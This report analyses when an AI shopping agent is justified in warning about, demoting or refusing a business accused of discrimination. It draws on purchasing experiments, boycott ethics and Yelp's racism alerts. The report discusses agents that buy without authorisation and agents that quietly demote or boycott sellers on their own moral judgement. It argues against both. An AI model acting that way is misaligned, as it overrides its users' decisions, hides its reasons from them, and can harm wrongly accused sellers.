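# How much evidence an AI agent needs before it avoids a business accused of discrimination

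## What it means for an AI agent to sanction a business

An AI agent is an AI system that searches, recommends or buys on behalf of a person or organisation. It sanctions a business when it makes that business worse off because of alleged wrongdoing. The sanction may be as small as a warning under a search result or as large as a refusal to buy. This report covers alleged discrimination, such as a hotel turning away Black guests or an employer discarding applications from women over forty.

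People have long boycotted businesses accused of discrimination, usually on patchy evidence, and an agent's evidence is no better. It finds an angry review, a lawsuit on which no judge has ruled or a score from a ratings company, and still has to decide whether to make the booking it was asked to make. An agent that waits for certainty keeps sending customers to firms that discriminated, but acting too readily takes money from firms that did nothing wrong. How much evidence the agent needs depends a good deal on what action it plans to take.

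### What shopping agents do in late 2026

Most people who shop with AI use it to help them choose, then pay for the product themselves. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose on Black Friday 2026, while agents placed about one order in 6,150. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is roughly $1 for every $2,000 of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. Agent spending is growing fast from this small base. Stripe figures in Faisal's *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (2026) show that agents spent 95% more on Black Friday than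 on the Friday before, and that one in three people using them was new to it.

Part of the gap between choosing and paying comes from shoppers, more of whom use AI to shop than trust it to pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle a transaction. In a larger survey, of 25,590 people, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites that survey as background to its experiments on when agents buy without asking.

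The caution looks reasonable. According to Wahba, Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research described in Broderick's *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (2026).

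Shops are the other obstacle, because some of them block AI agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). eBay has also moved towards blocking agents. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* attributes the blocking to a desire for control, whatever reasons the marketplaces give. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, says that a retailer like Amazon can sell human visitors' attention to advertisers and pitch them extra products, but can't sell an agent's attention. Amazon does not object to the technology itself, since its own Buy for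 Me agent completes purchases on other companies' sites, as The Information has reported.

Other retailers give AI agents some access. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed Muse. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes three more arrangements. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. If a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket. The same source reports that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website.

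An AI agent's refusal to pay currently affects very few orders, but its choice of what to recommend and what to mention about each seller can reach half the shoppers in the market. These milder sanctions therefore have more commercial effect. If a marketplace blocks outside agents, they can still advise users against a seller, but only the marketplace's own agent can refuse at the checkout, and it works for a company with an interest in the sale going through.

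### From a warning to a blacklist

Take a hotel that two former guests have accused of turning them away because of their race. An agent that knows of the accusation has five things it could do about it, in rising order of severity:

1. Tell the user. The agent recommends the hotel as before and adds a sentence about what the two guests allege.
2. Rank it lower. The hotel drops from first place in the results to ninth.
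3. Ask first. The agent would ordinarily have booked the room by itself, but it stops and asks whether the user wants to go ahead.
4. Refuse to buy. The agent will not book the hotel, and perhaps suggests another.
5. Share a blacklist. The agent passes the hotel's name to other agents or adds it to a common list, and the hotel loses the custom of people who have never heard of the accusation.

The order roughly follows how much the hotel stands to lose, and it is debatable. Ranking the hotel lower probably loses it fewer bookings than asking the user a question at payment. But the user can answer a question, whereas nobody sees the drop from first place to ninth, so neither the user nor the hotel can object if the accusation was false. Someone who minds secrecy more than lost sales would put ranking lower further down the list. Sharing a blacklist differs in kind from the other four because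 it spreads one agent's mistake to many others.

Shimizu and colleagues used a similar scale with three steps: don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically. They studied ordinary purchasing risks, such as thin product information or a no-returns sale, rather than accusations against sellers. Fifteen people played a described shopper and chose, for each case, the furthest step they would let an agent take. They chose "confirm first" about half the time. The sixteen AI models, which had a standing instruction not to bother the user unless necessary, chose it in about 4% of cases and otherwise either bought or walked away. If agents treat accusations the same way, they will hardly ever check with the user by default, even though people often want them to.

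### Whose boycott it is

A user who tells an agent never to order from a certain restaurant chain has already judged the chain. The user may be wrong, but whether a person needs any proof before taking their custom elsewhere is a question about the person. The agent only carries out the instruction. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, describe this arrangement as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party hands a decision to another who has different information and possibly different aims. When the user has stated a boycott, the main concern is therefore whether the agent keeps to it.

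Agents follow their users' purchasing rules imperfectly. Shimizu and colleagues gave models a short card of rules for each participant, based on that participant's earlier choices (for example, confirm first when the item cannot be returned). Without a card, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the participant had not authorised an automatic purchase. With one, the range fell to 11% to 48%, a large improvement that still left many unauthorised purchases. The models followed price limits far more reliably, buying in only 0.4% of cases when an item cost more than the user's stated maximum. A boycott of a single named seller seems more like a price limit than a card of rules, so agents will probably respect it fairly well, though the experiment did not test one.

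At the opposite end, the agent avoids the business without any instruction from the user. The judgement then belongs to the agent, or more exactly to the developer whose training determined what the agent treats as a reason to stay away. An outside observer may not recognise it as a judgement. Reusens and colleagues point out that an agent cannot directly observe what its user wants, so it infers this from the request, the conversation so far, past behaviour and any available demographic information. An agent could conclude from a user's age and neighbourhood that they would want to boycott the business, and do it for them without saying so. That would be a poor way to oppose discrimination, because the agent would be treating its own user differently based on traits like age or race.

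Many requests will fall somewhere between these two. A user who says "Don't book me anywhere racist" tells the agent that they care a good deal about avoiding such hotels, but not whether a particular hotel is one. The agent has to decide how probable that is. The same is true of a purchasing agent at a company whose supplier code forbids discrimination, and of any agent acting on its own judgement.

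### Five grounds

What the agent relies on to decide that is its ground. There are five, and they differ in how much checking lies behind them.

An accusation is a claim made outside any official process, such as a customer's review, a former employee's post, or a newspaper article that quotes either. A lawsuit takes an accusation to court. The person suing has to put specific facts in writing and usually pays a lawyer or persuades one to work on contingency, but no judge has weighed the claims when the suit is filed. An official finding comes from a court or an agency that has examined evidence, normally from both sides. A rating is a score that a third party calculates, and it may combine accusations, lawsuits and findings into one number without showing which of them affected it.

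The last ground is the agent's own inference, which needs no accusation. The agent looks at the staff photographs on a company's website, or the pattern in a few hundred reviews, and concludes that something is wrong. Experiments by Shimizu and colleagues give some reason to be wary of letting agents act on such conclusions. In 60% of the purchases that models made on weak product evidence, the model had correctly marked the evidence as missing or conflicting but bought the product anyway.

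A seller can lose business simply because it has no rating. In one test by the same researchers, everything about the purchase was favourable except that the seller was unrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought automatically from that seller, two Gemini 2.5 models did so about a quarter of the time, and the least cautious models did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Avoiding the seller here is not a sanction, because nobody had alleged any wrongdoing, but the results show that a seller's treatment can depend almost entirely on which model the customer uses.

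These grounds often depend on one another. Suppose a man loses his job and posts that his manager fired him for being Muslim. A local paper reports the post, he sues, and a ratings company lowers the employer's score because of the press coverage. An agent that then searches the web will find an accusation, a news story, a lawsuit and a bad rating, and may infer a pattern, even though all four come from one man's account of one event. He may well be telling the truth, but the agent has much less evidence than it appears to have.

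### What the law means by discrimination

Two quite different things go by the name of discrimination in law, and an accusation often leaves open which one it alleges.

In the first kind of discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, a business treats someone worse because of a trait the law protects, such as race, sex, religion or disability. The reason for the treatment makes it unlawful. A hotel may turn a guest away because it is full but not because he is Black, though the two refusals look the same to a passer-by.

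The second is disparate impact, in which a business applies a rule that mentions no protected trait but disadvantages one group more than another, without a good enough justification. The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests from anyone it hired into its better-paid departments. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a far higher rate than white ones, and the company could not show that either had much to do with job performance. The court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it had meant to discriminate. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

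In the United States, unequal hiring results can start a disparate impact case but do not settle it. The employer can defend the rule that produced them by showing that the job requires it, and the dispute may then turn to whether another rule would have worked as well with less unequal results.

An agent that reads "this company discriminates against women" therefore needs to know whether the claim is about disparate treatment or disparate impact, because different evidence bears on each. Disparate treatment depends on motive, which outsiders have to infer from remarks or from how the business treated otherwise similar people. Disparate impact depends on statistics and on whether the rule is justified, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files. Disparate impact is also probably more common, since plenty of ordinary rules have unequal effects of some size, and presumably far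 fewer businesses turn people away because of their race. An agent that doesn't distinguish the two will misjudge how probable the accusation was before it considered any evidence.

### How probable the wrongdoing has to be

After weighing its evidence, the agent assigns a probability *p* that the business did what it is accused of. This is the posterior probability. The prior probability is the one it assigned before seeing the evidence. The agent can mistakenly sanction a business that did not do it (a false sanction, whose harm is *F*) or leave alone one that did (a missed sanction, whose harm is *M*).

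If the agent sanctions, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Sanctioning is the cheaper course when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the standard of proof, meaning how probable the wrongdoing must be before this particular sanction is justified. It depends only on the ratio of how bad a false sanction is to how bad a missed one is. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, roughly the "more likely than not" test that courts use in ordinary civil cases. If a false sanction is four times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Read literally, the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

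Most of the disagreement will be over what to put into the formula. *F* includes the business's lost sales and damaged reputation, and the user's worse or more expensive purchase. *M* includes the money that goes to a firm that discriminates and the weaker pressure on it to stop. It also includes the harm to a user whom the firm then mistreats, so *M* is larger when the agent is booking the hotel for a Black traveller than for a white one. There is no agreed way to weigh these harms against each other, and the four-to-one ratio is only an illustration.

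The probability that an accused firm discriminates is easy to misjudge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 firms in a trade discriminate, which makes the prior 10%. Over a year, 30% of the discriminating firms are publicly accused, and so are 5% of the others, through misunderstandings, grudges or mistaken identity. A discriminating firm is therefore six times as likely to be accused as an innocent one. But because most firms are innocent, the 75 accused firms include 45 innocent ones (5% of 900) and only 30 that discriminate (30% of 100). The posterior probability is 30/75, or 40%, which is four times the prior but only half of the 80% that the agent needs before it refuses to buy.

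Suppose the agent still refuses to deal with any of the 75 accused firms. If a missed sanction counts as one unit of harm and a false sanction as four, its 45 false sanctions add up to 180 units. Ignoring every accusation would have meant 30 missed sanctions among the accused firms, or 30 units. The 70 discriminating firms that nobody accused go unsanctioned under either policy.

If a second accusation comes from someone with no connection to the first accuser, and is also six times as likely against a guilty firm as against an innocent one, the posterior rises to exactly 80%, which meets the threshold but does not exceed it. A third such accusation raises it to 96%. If the second accusation merely repeats the first, as the newspaper report of the fired man's post does, the probability stays at 40%. The prior matters as much. If only 2% of firms in the trade discriminated, one accusation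 would raise the probability to about 11%; if 30% did, it would rise to 72%. For most trades nobody knows the true share, and if an agent guesses it, the resulting probability depends heavily on that guess.

Instead of refusing to buy, the agent can tell the user about the accusation and let them decide. An innocent hotel will lose some bookings this way, but not all of them, because some users will look into the claim and others will ignore it. If this reduces the harm of a false sanction from four times *M* to half of *M*, the threshold falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 33%, so the 40% that was far too low for a refusal is high enough for a warning.

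However, a warning also does less to a guilty hotel. *M* is the good lost when the agent holds back, and less is lost by holding back a mild sanction than a severe one. If *F* and *M* shrink in the same proportion, the threshold stays at 80%. It falls only if the milder step spares innocent businesses more than it spares guilty ones. A warning plausibly does that, at least where the user can check the claim, since checking should discredit false accusations more often than true ones. Moving the hotel from first place to ninth without telling the user leaves nothing to check, so it may need nearly as much proof as a refusal even if it harms the hotel much less.

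## Whether refusing to buy needs proof at all

The threshold formula is based on the assumption that people should have some evidence against a business before avoiding it. A shopper might reply that they don't owe the business any proof of discrimination, just as nobody has to prove that a hotel's carpets are ugly before booking elsewhere.

Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, set out this argument from freedom of contract before questioning it. In a market economy, people are as free to refuse contracts as to make them. If customers may pass over a firm because of its prices, its image or their own taste, they may also pass over it because of how it behaves. On this view, a boycott is an ordinary refusal to buy, made on principle. Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, call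 something close to this the commonsense view. It holds that no company has a right to anyone's business, so a customer who leaves does the company no wrong.

The argument from freedom of contract seems right about refusing to buy. A wrongly accused hotel can't demand a booking, so it is hard to see what it could demand from a guest who stayed away. But the argument doesn't cover telling other people why. Although a warning is the mildest thing an agent can do about an accusation, freedom of contract gives it no support, because a warning is a statement about the hotel and the hotel has an interest in whether it is true. The same applies to a shared blacklist.

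"Any reason" can't be taken quite literally, either. Lechterman and colleagues recall the "Don't buy Jewish" campaigns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and later boycotts of companies that welcomed gay customers. Those campaigns wronged their targets even though no shopkeeper had a right to any particular sale. But they were wrong because of their motive, so they don't show that a well-meaning buyer with thin evidence does anything wrong.

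A buyer also has less freedom to refuse after signing a contract. If an agent books a room in March and the accusation appears in April, the hotel already has a claim on the guest. Mills and Saprai defend a qualified legal right to break such a contract on grounds of conscience. They base this right on the customer's moral integrity, which a person can protect by withdrawing even if the firm never notices. They don't base it on the boycott's chances of success, because one customer rarely changes a firm's conduct and can hardly estimate whether enough others will join in.

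American constitutional law also gives boycotters considerable protection. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants in 1966. Many of their demands, such as desegregated schools and Black police officers, were for local officials to meet, not merchants. The merchants sued, and a state judge awarded them about $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott and that the merchants could recover only the losses caused by violence or threats of violence. The residents did not have to prove that each merchant had discriminated. Still, the ruling is about when a state may make boycotters pay damages, not whether they chose their targets fairly. The boycotters were also citizens who knew their grievances at first hand, and an agent that has read two reviews by strangers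 is in a much weaker position.

### What the buyer is trying to do

How much evidence a refusal to buy needs depends on its purpose. *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (Radzik 2017) considers four things boycotters may be doing: avoiding complicity, protesting, punishing, or coercing. In Radzik's view, each fits some real boycotts and is difficult to justify in its own way. The case of the accused hotel shows how the evidence needed differs among the four.

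A guest who wants to avoid complicity is trying to keep their own money out of something wrong, and a serious risk seems enough to justify that. If there is an equally good hotel nearby, a 40% chance that the first one turns Black guests away is plenty of reason to choose the other, just as a 40% chance of food poisoning is a reason to eat somewhere else. The guest accuses nobody and needn't tell anyone, so an innocent hotel would lose one booking.

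Protesters address an audience, so they need enough evidence to support what they tell it. Someone who says "Two guests have made a serious complaint and the hotel should explain itself" needs the complaint to exist and not be absurd, while someone who says "This hotel is racist" needs good reason to think that it is. An agent that skips the hotel without telling anyone is not protesting, because it has no audience.

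Punishment is justified only if the person is guilty, because it makes them suffer for what they did. A 40% probability of guilt is far too low, and even a guilty hotel has a complaint if the penalty is too large. Mills and Saprai, citing Radzik, raise the worry that many separate decisions to stop buying can add up to a punishment out of proportion to the wrong. They also raise Radzik's question of what burden of proof and standard of evidence boycotters observe before they act.

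Coercion is meant to change what the hotel does in future, so it requires evidence that the hotel is still discriminating and that it could stop. An incident from eight years ago doesn't show that the discrimination continues. Sanctioning an innocent hotel is especially bad here, because that hotel can't end the pressure by starting to treat its guests equally, as a guilty one could.

A user who says "I don't want my money going to a place like that" is asking the agent to help them avoid complicity, while one who says "make them pay for it" is asking for punishment. "Don't book me anywhere racist" is probably a request to avoid complicity. In that case, the agent can act on a fairly low probability that the accusation is true, provided it acts only for this user and doesn't publicize the reason.

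An obvious objection is that the hotel loses the same amount of money whatever the guest's motive. Weak evidence is enough to justify avoiding complicity partly because one guest's business hardly matters to the hotel. But if ten thousand guests use the same agent and it applies the same low standard for all of them, the hotel may close even though nobody intended to punish it.

### Hussain on consumer vigilantes

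The philosopher Waheed Hussain thought boycotts had a more basic problem than weak evidence. In *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012), he argued that people who use their spending to change society are taking part in law-making without accepting its rules. He compared them to a rich person who bribes politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor. The policy may be an improvement, but the method is wrong. Boycotts similarly give more say to whoever has more money and better organisation, and they settle public questions by bargaining power rather than argument.

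Hussain's target is limited to purchases meant at least partly to give others an economic incentive to behave differently. Someone who only wants clean hands is outside it, and so is someone shopping on price and quality. In Radzik's terms, Hussain's complaint is mostly about coercion. He held that such a boycott is permissible only if it meets six conditions, which Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote in full. In plainer words they are:

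1. The boycott takes away nobody's basic liberties, such as freedom of religion.
2. It pursues a reasonable idea of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue.
4. The people who direct it represent the relevant points of view and deliberate properly.
5. They produce standards and arguments that could become the basis of legislation.
6. They aim to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislative agenda.

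In most democracies, the list oddly rules out boycotting a hotel accused of racial discrimination. The law banned such discrimination long ago, so the democratic process has dealt with the issue and the boycott fails the third condition whatever the evidence. Hussain made an exception for gravely unjust legal orders such as apartheid, but that doesn't cover a hotel that breaks a just law. Matsuo (2023), in *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?* ("Is ethical consumption a threat to liberal democracy?"), reports that the philosopher Brian Berkey raised the same objection about discrimination against women. Berkey argued that no boycott over it could ever qualify because legislators have acted, even though the practice continues inside organisations.

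The list also has no condition about evidence. A representative and deliberative campaign with good legislative proposals could meet all six conditions and still target the wrong hotel.

In *Ethical Consumerism*, MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend what they are willing to call market vigilantism. As Matsuo explains their argument, Hussain idealised formal politics. Companies already shape legislation through lobbying, donations and advertising, and consumers who band together are often pushing back against that power. MacDonald and Barry also argue that the bribery comparison fails because a boycott corrupts no official, and that demanding more of a firm than the law requires doesn't overturn the law. But they think boycotters have a duty to question how reliable their beliefs are, look for further information where it isn't hard to get, and hold back if they can't find reasonable grounds.

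Fink and Schubert object to Hussain's special treatment of motive. Suppose a boycotter who is violating Hussain's conditions stops caring about anyone else but keeps buying the same things because they are cheap. Hussain's view implies that this person stops acting wrongly by becoming selfish, which is hard to believe. Fink and Schubert add that Hussain's reasoning is about practices that actually change society. A single purchase from a large company changes nothing, whatever the buyer intends, while shopping for the lowest price has caused whole towns to grow or empty out.

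Fink and Schubert also accuse Hussain of contradicting himself. He exempts ordinary shopping from the democratic conditions because trade leaves people better off, yet he agrees that ordinary shopping transforms society, which is his reason for applying the conditions. This seems the weaker objection, since Hussain could treat the benefits of trade as an exception, and Fink and Schubert themselves describe a similar repair. Their point about motive is harder to answer. If the effect of a purchase matters more than the intention behind it, a lone shopper bears little responsibility, but the developer of a widely used agent bears a good deal, even if it never meant to change anything.

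In *Consumption and Social Change*, Hassoun argues that what consumers may do depends on whether their society's institutions are just. If they are, people may buy as they like within the rules. If they are not, people may still use their spending to bring about positive change, within moral limits and without following Hussain's democratic procedure. But the change must actually be positive, not just believed to be, so boycotting an innocent hotel is not permissible on this account, even if the boycotter is sincere.

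That standard is demanding and hard to follow, because buyers learn only afterwards, if at all, whether they were right. In *Democratic ethical consumption and social justice*, Albertsen (2022) makes the related complaint that Hassoun's examples compare outcomes that are already known, while real choices are uncertain, which is a reason to deliberate with others before acting. Albertsen accepts that Hussain's third, fifth and sixth conditions are too strict as written and keeps a version of the fourth.

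Matsuo reaches much the same conclusion, keeping the requirements of respect for basic liberties and a reasonable idea of the common good, which hardly any of the critics dispute. Matsuo also keeps a looser version of the demand for deliberation, under which boycotters make clear whose interests they represent and stay open to argument, but drops the privileged place of legislation. Further requirements are that the harm be proportionate, that public information about the alleged wrong be accurate, and that boycotters check their facts and refrain if the facts don't hold up. So the writers who defend boycotts most warmly also come closest to requiring proof. They don't quantify it, and what counts as a reasonable effort to check surely depends on who is checking. An agent can read the court file much faster than a person can, so it has less excuse for not reading it.

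### When the boycotter is a company

The closest precedent for a widely used AI agent refusing to buy may be a boycott by corporations. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook and other social media platforms over how the platforms handled hateful content, many at the request of the #StopHateForProfit campaign. Lechterman and colleagues used this boycott to ask whether companies may boycott on the same terms as individuals.

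One proposal borrows five conditions for any boycott from the ethics of war. The boycott needs a just cause and a plausible route to success. Its harm to the target must be proportionate, with as little harm as possible to bystanders. It should come only after more deliberative methods have failed, and it should make public demands that the target could meet. The first three conditions are stricter when a company is the one boycotting. The cause must be of critical moral importance, such as widespread violations of human rights. Success must be highly plausible, and the company should be ready to compensate innocent parties whom it seriously harms.

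Some of their reasons apply almost unchanged to agents. Companies have far more economic power than citizens, so their boycotts widen an existing inequality of influence. It is also unclear in whose name a company boycotts, because executives can take a position without consulting employees or shareholders. This problem is worse when a developer's agent avoids a particular hotel on behalf of several million users, none of whom knows it is doing so. Finally, a company may take up a moral cause to hurt a competitor, and outsiders often can't tell when it has. The same problem arises whenever a marketplace's own agent steers customers away from a rival seller.

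The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike an advertiser, spends its users' money rather than its own. The companies also announced what they were doing, so Facebook could answer them. They knew roughly what Facebook had done and disagreed with it mainly about whether that was acceptable. Lechterman and colleagues therefore designed their strict conditions for a case in which the basic facts were fairly clear, and their verdict on that case was "reasonably strong overall but not certain". It would be strange to ask less of a powerful agent that is unsure what happened.

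### Whether the buyer's freedom passes to the agent

When a user tells an agent to follow a particular boycott, the agent is exercising the user's freedom of contract, so it owes the seller no more proof than the user does.

An agent that refuses on its own judgement, however, owes its user grounds even if it owes the seller none. Suppose a human assistant is told to book a hotel, hears a rumour about it and books a different one. The freedom to refuse belonged to the employer, because it was the employer's money and trip. The hotel may still have no claim to the booking, but the employer is entitled to ask why they didn't get the room they wanted, and "I was free to refuse for any reason" is no answer. An appeal to conscience doesn't justify the refusal either, because Mills and Saprai's argument concerns the integrity of the person who would otherwise be paying, and that person hasn't objected.

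The two best-known developers have published similar rules. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. If Claude objects to a task on moral grounds, it can raise the concern, suggest an alternative or decline to take part, but if it declines, it should say so rather than quietly do a worse job. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of acting alone on a moral conclusion, because Claude often can't verify what it reads or see the wider situation, it can't always stop to consult a colleague, and people deliberately try to deceive it. All copies of a model also share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes compound.

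In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids a model to adopt certain goals for their own sake, including enforcing laws or morality, and gives vigilantism as an example. It also forbids a model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts, and expects an agent to stay within a scope of action that the user has agreed to.

Both sets of rules allow an agent to tell the user about the two guests' complaint and ask whether to go ahead. Secretly moving the hotel from first place to ninth seems to break both. Neither company's document sets a standard of proof for accusations against sellers, so it is unclear how strong a complaint should be before the agent mentions it.

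There is some evidence that users would welcome an agent with moral rules if the rules were already settled. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish deciding what is right from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that somebody else has already made. In their first experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company that checked the ethics of its manufacturing. Half read that an AI system did the checking and half that an executive did, with the same duties and the same financial temptation to ignore problems. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to buy the shoes was 4.88 with the AI system and 4.53 with the executive. The researchers found a similar gap among 396 Australian students, for T-shirts and for milk.

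The gap was much wider in an experiment about a bank, where 299 people gave average ratings of 5.24 and 4.21. Participants also suspected the AI system less of ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36), and the researchers attribute part of its advantage to that. In another experiment, they told some participants that the checker had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines. People still suspected the AI system somewhat less than the human (4.84 against 5.34).

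This trust could easily be misplaced. An AI system has no bonus to protect, but the company that runs it may have a lot to protect, and a shopper who thinks the agent is disinterested is less likely to ask who benefits when a seller disappears from the results. The scenarios also resemble the work of some agents more than others. A purchasing agent that enforces its employer's supplier code is doing roughly what participants approved of, since the shoe company's AI system was checking its own company's operations against standards the company had adopted. Refusing to book a hotel because of what two strangers wrote about it is very different.

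## Accusations and press reports: Yelp's warnings about racism

During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, people who had only read about a business accused of racism were reviewing it on Yelp, an American review site, without ever having visited. On 8 October, Yelp announced two levels of warning for the pages of such businesses. These resemble the mildest sanction an AI agent can apply, which is to warn its user. Yelp also published a standard of evidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their models don't include one.

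The lower level is the Public Attention Alert. A business gets one if it attracts a rush of reviews because it has been accused of racist behaviour or been the target of it. The higher level is the Business Accused of Racist Behavior Alert. According to GBH's *Yelp Will Label Businesses Accused of Racist Behavior* (2020), this alert requires a link to an article from a "credible media outlet" and "resounding evidence of egregious, racist actions" by an owner or employee, such as the use of racist slurs or symbols.

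The higher-level alert begins "Recently someone associated with this business was accused of racist behavior", according to Search Engine Land's *Yelp introduces new ‘business accused of racist behavior’ consumer alert*. So even with resounding evidence, Yelp reports the accusation without confirming it.

### From a rush of reviews to an alert

One complaint isn't enough to start the process. Soon after the announcement, a reviewer called the Eight4Nine restaurant in Palm Springs a "racist organization" and named Willie Rhine, one of its owners. KESQ's *Palm Springs restaurant owners respond to Yelp review* traces the review to an argument about face coverings between an Asian customer and another owner, John Paschal. Paschal said the confrontation wasn't racist, and Rhine said he wasn't there. The restaurant received no alert. Yelp promised to check whether the review broke its policies,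 but added that it "does not take sides in factual disputes".

If many reviews arrive at once, Yelp's software detects the spike and staff may stop anyone from posting more. Yelp accepts only reviews based on first-hand experience, so a review by someone who only saw the news breaks the rules even if its author is right about the business. Moderators then investigate the cause of the spike. They post the lower alert by default and escalate it only if they find both the resounding evidence and the news article. Yelp (2023) describes this step as "a thorough investigation of media reports about the alleged incident", which suggests that moderators examine the coverage more than the incident.

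The alert stays up for days or several weeks. Once the rush of reviews is over, moderators remove the alert and delete the reviews that don't describe a first-hand experience. Search Engine Land reported at the launch that Yelp had no formal appeal process, though owners who felt wrongly labelled could contact its moderators.

Yelp (2021) adds an exception: a business that has taken public corrective action, such as apologising or dismissing the employee responsible, doesn't get the higher alert. This makes sense if the purpose is to change how businesses behave or to tell customers what to expect, but less sense if it is to punish, because an apology doesn't undo the wrong. Yelp doesn't seem to have applied the exception strictly. GBH reports that one of the first businesses to get the higher alert was the New York law office of Aaron Schlossberg, who had shouted a racist rant at restaurant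 employees for speaking Spanish. The rant was in 2018 and he had since apologised, though Yelp may have considered the apology inadequate.

Yelp also said it had no plans to publish a list of the businesses it had flagged for racism, according to Claims Journal's *Yelp’s New ‘Racist’ Alert Raises Concerns Among Small Businesses*. In 2024, it began showing a permanent history of past alerts on the pages of businesses it had caught manipulating reviews or threatening reviewers with dubious legal action, but that history leaves out alerts about racism. The difference seems reasonable, since Yelp can investigate suspicious reviews using its own records but has to rely on other people's accounts of what happened in a restaurant.

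### How often Yelp used each alert

Yelp placed more than 450 of the lower-level alerts between 26 May and 30 September 2020, according to *Yelp allows users to call out businesses for racist conduct* (Jennings, 2020).

| Year | Lower alerts | Higher alerts | Reviews removed with lower alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from 25 May) | 550 | 2 | no separate figure |
| 2021 | combined figure only | no separate figure | combined figure only |
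| 2022 | 197 | 3 | 16,100+ |
| 2023 | 187 | 0 | 15,400+ |
| 2024 | 113 | 2 | 17,000+ |
| 2025 | 266 | no separate figure | no separate figure |

SlashGear's *Yelp Reveals Pandemic Mandates Fueled Review Bombing In 2021* reports more than 420 alerts related to discrimination and 29,300 deleted reviews for 2021. But these figures combine the Public Attention Alert with the Unusual Activity Alert, which Yelp uses for surges of reviews about any subject in the news.

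The rise in 2025, from 113 to 266, is hard to interpret because the definition seems to have changed. Yelp's announcement of that year's figures describes the lower alert as covering "discriminatory behavior", whereas earlier reports referred only to racist behaviour. Some of the increase may therefore come from accusations about religion, disability or sexuality.

It is unclear whether the higher alert still exists. Its last two recorded uses are in Yelp's 2024 report. The company review published by Yelp (2026) omits it from the list of alert types and counts 1,955 alerts of all kinds in 2025. At most two of those fall outside the categories Yelp lists separately and could have been higher alerts, so Yelp either dropped the label or hardly used it.

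Yelp (2024) attributes about 60% of its media-related alerts in 2023 to viral social media posts. The share was again 60% in 2024 and rose to 75% in 2025. These percentages also cover alerts about politics, crime and other news, and Yelp doesn't publish a separate figure for racism.

Dividing the number of deleted reviews by the number of lower-level alerts gives about 80 reviews per business in 2022 and 2023, and about 150 in 2024. An agent that opened one of these pages before Yelp deleted the reviews could have found dozens of people calling the owner a racist, most of whom had seen the same post. If they were all repeating one person's accusation, their reviews would count as only one accusation.

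### Why so few escalations

In the four years with separate counts, Yelp placed 1,047 lower alerts and seven higher ones, about one in 150 of the total. Yelp therefore can't have wrongly given the higher label to more than seven businesses in those years, which limits the damage from false sanctions at that level. The counts don't show how many businesses deserved the higher label but didn't get it.

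Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of the businesses with lower alerts were accused of racism and the rest were targets of it. If only seven of the 600 did something egregious, and Yelp picked out those seven, it made no mistakes. If 300 did, Yelp missed at least 293, or about 98%. Yelp's published counts would be the same in both cases, and nobody has since established which accusations were true.

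Several of Yelp's rules also limit the number of higher alerts for reasons unrelated to whether the accusations are true. A restaurant that quietly gives Black customers the worst tables may never do anything egregious enough to qualify, and an incident in a small town may never reach a newspaper. The exception for corrective action also excludes some of the best-supported accusations, because a business that apologises has often admitted what happened. An agent shouldn't treat the lack of a higher alert as evidence of innocence.

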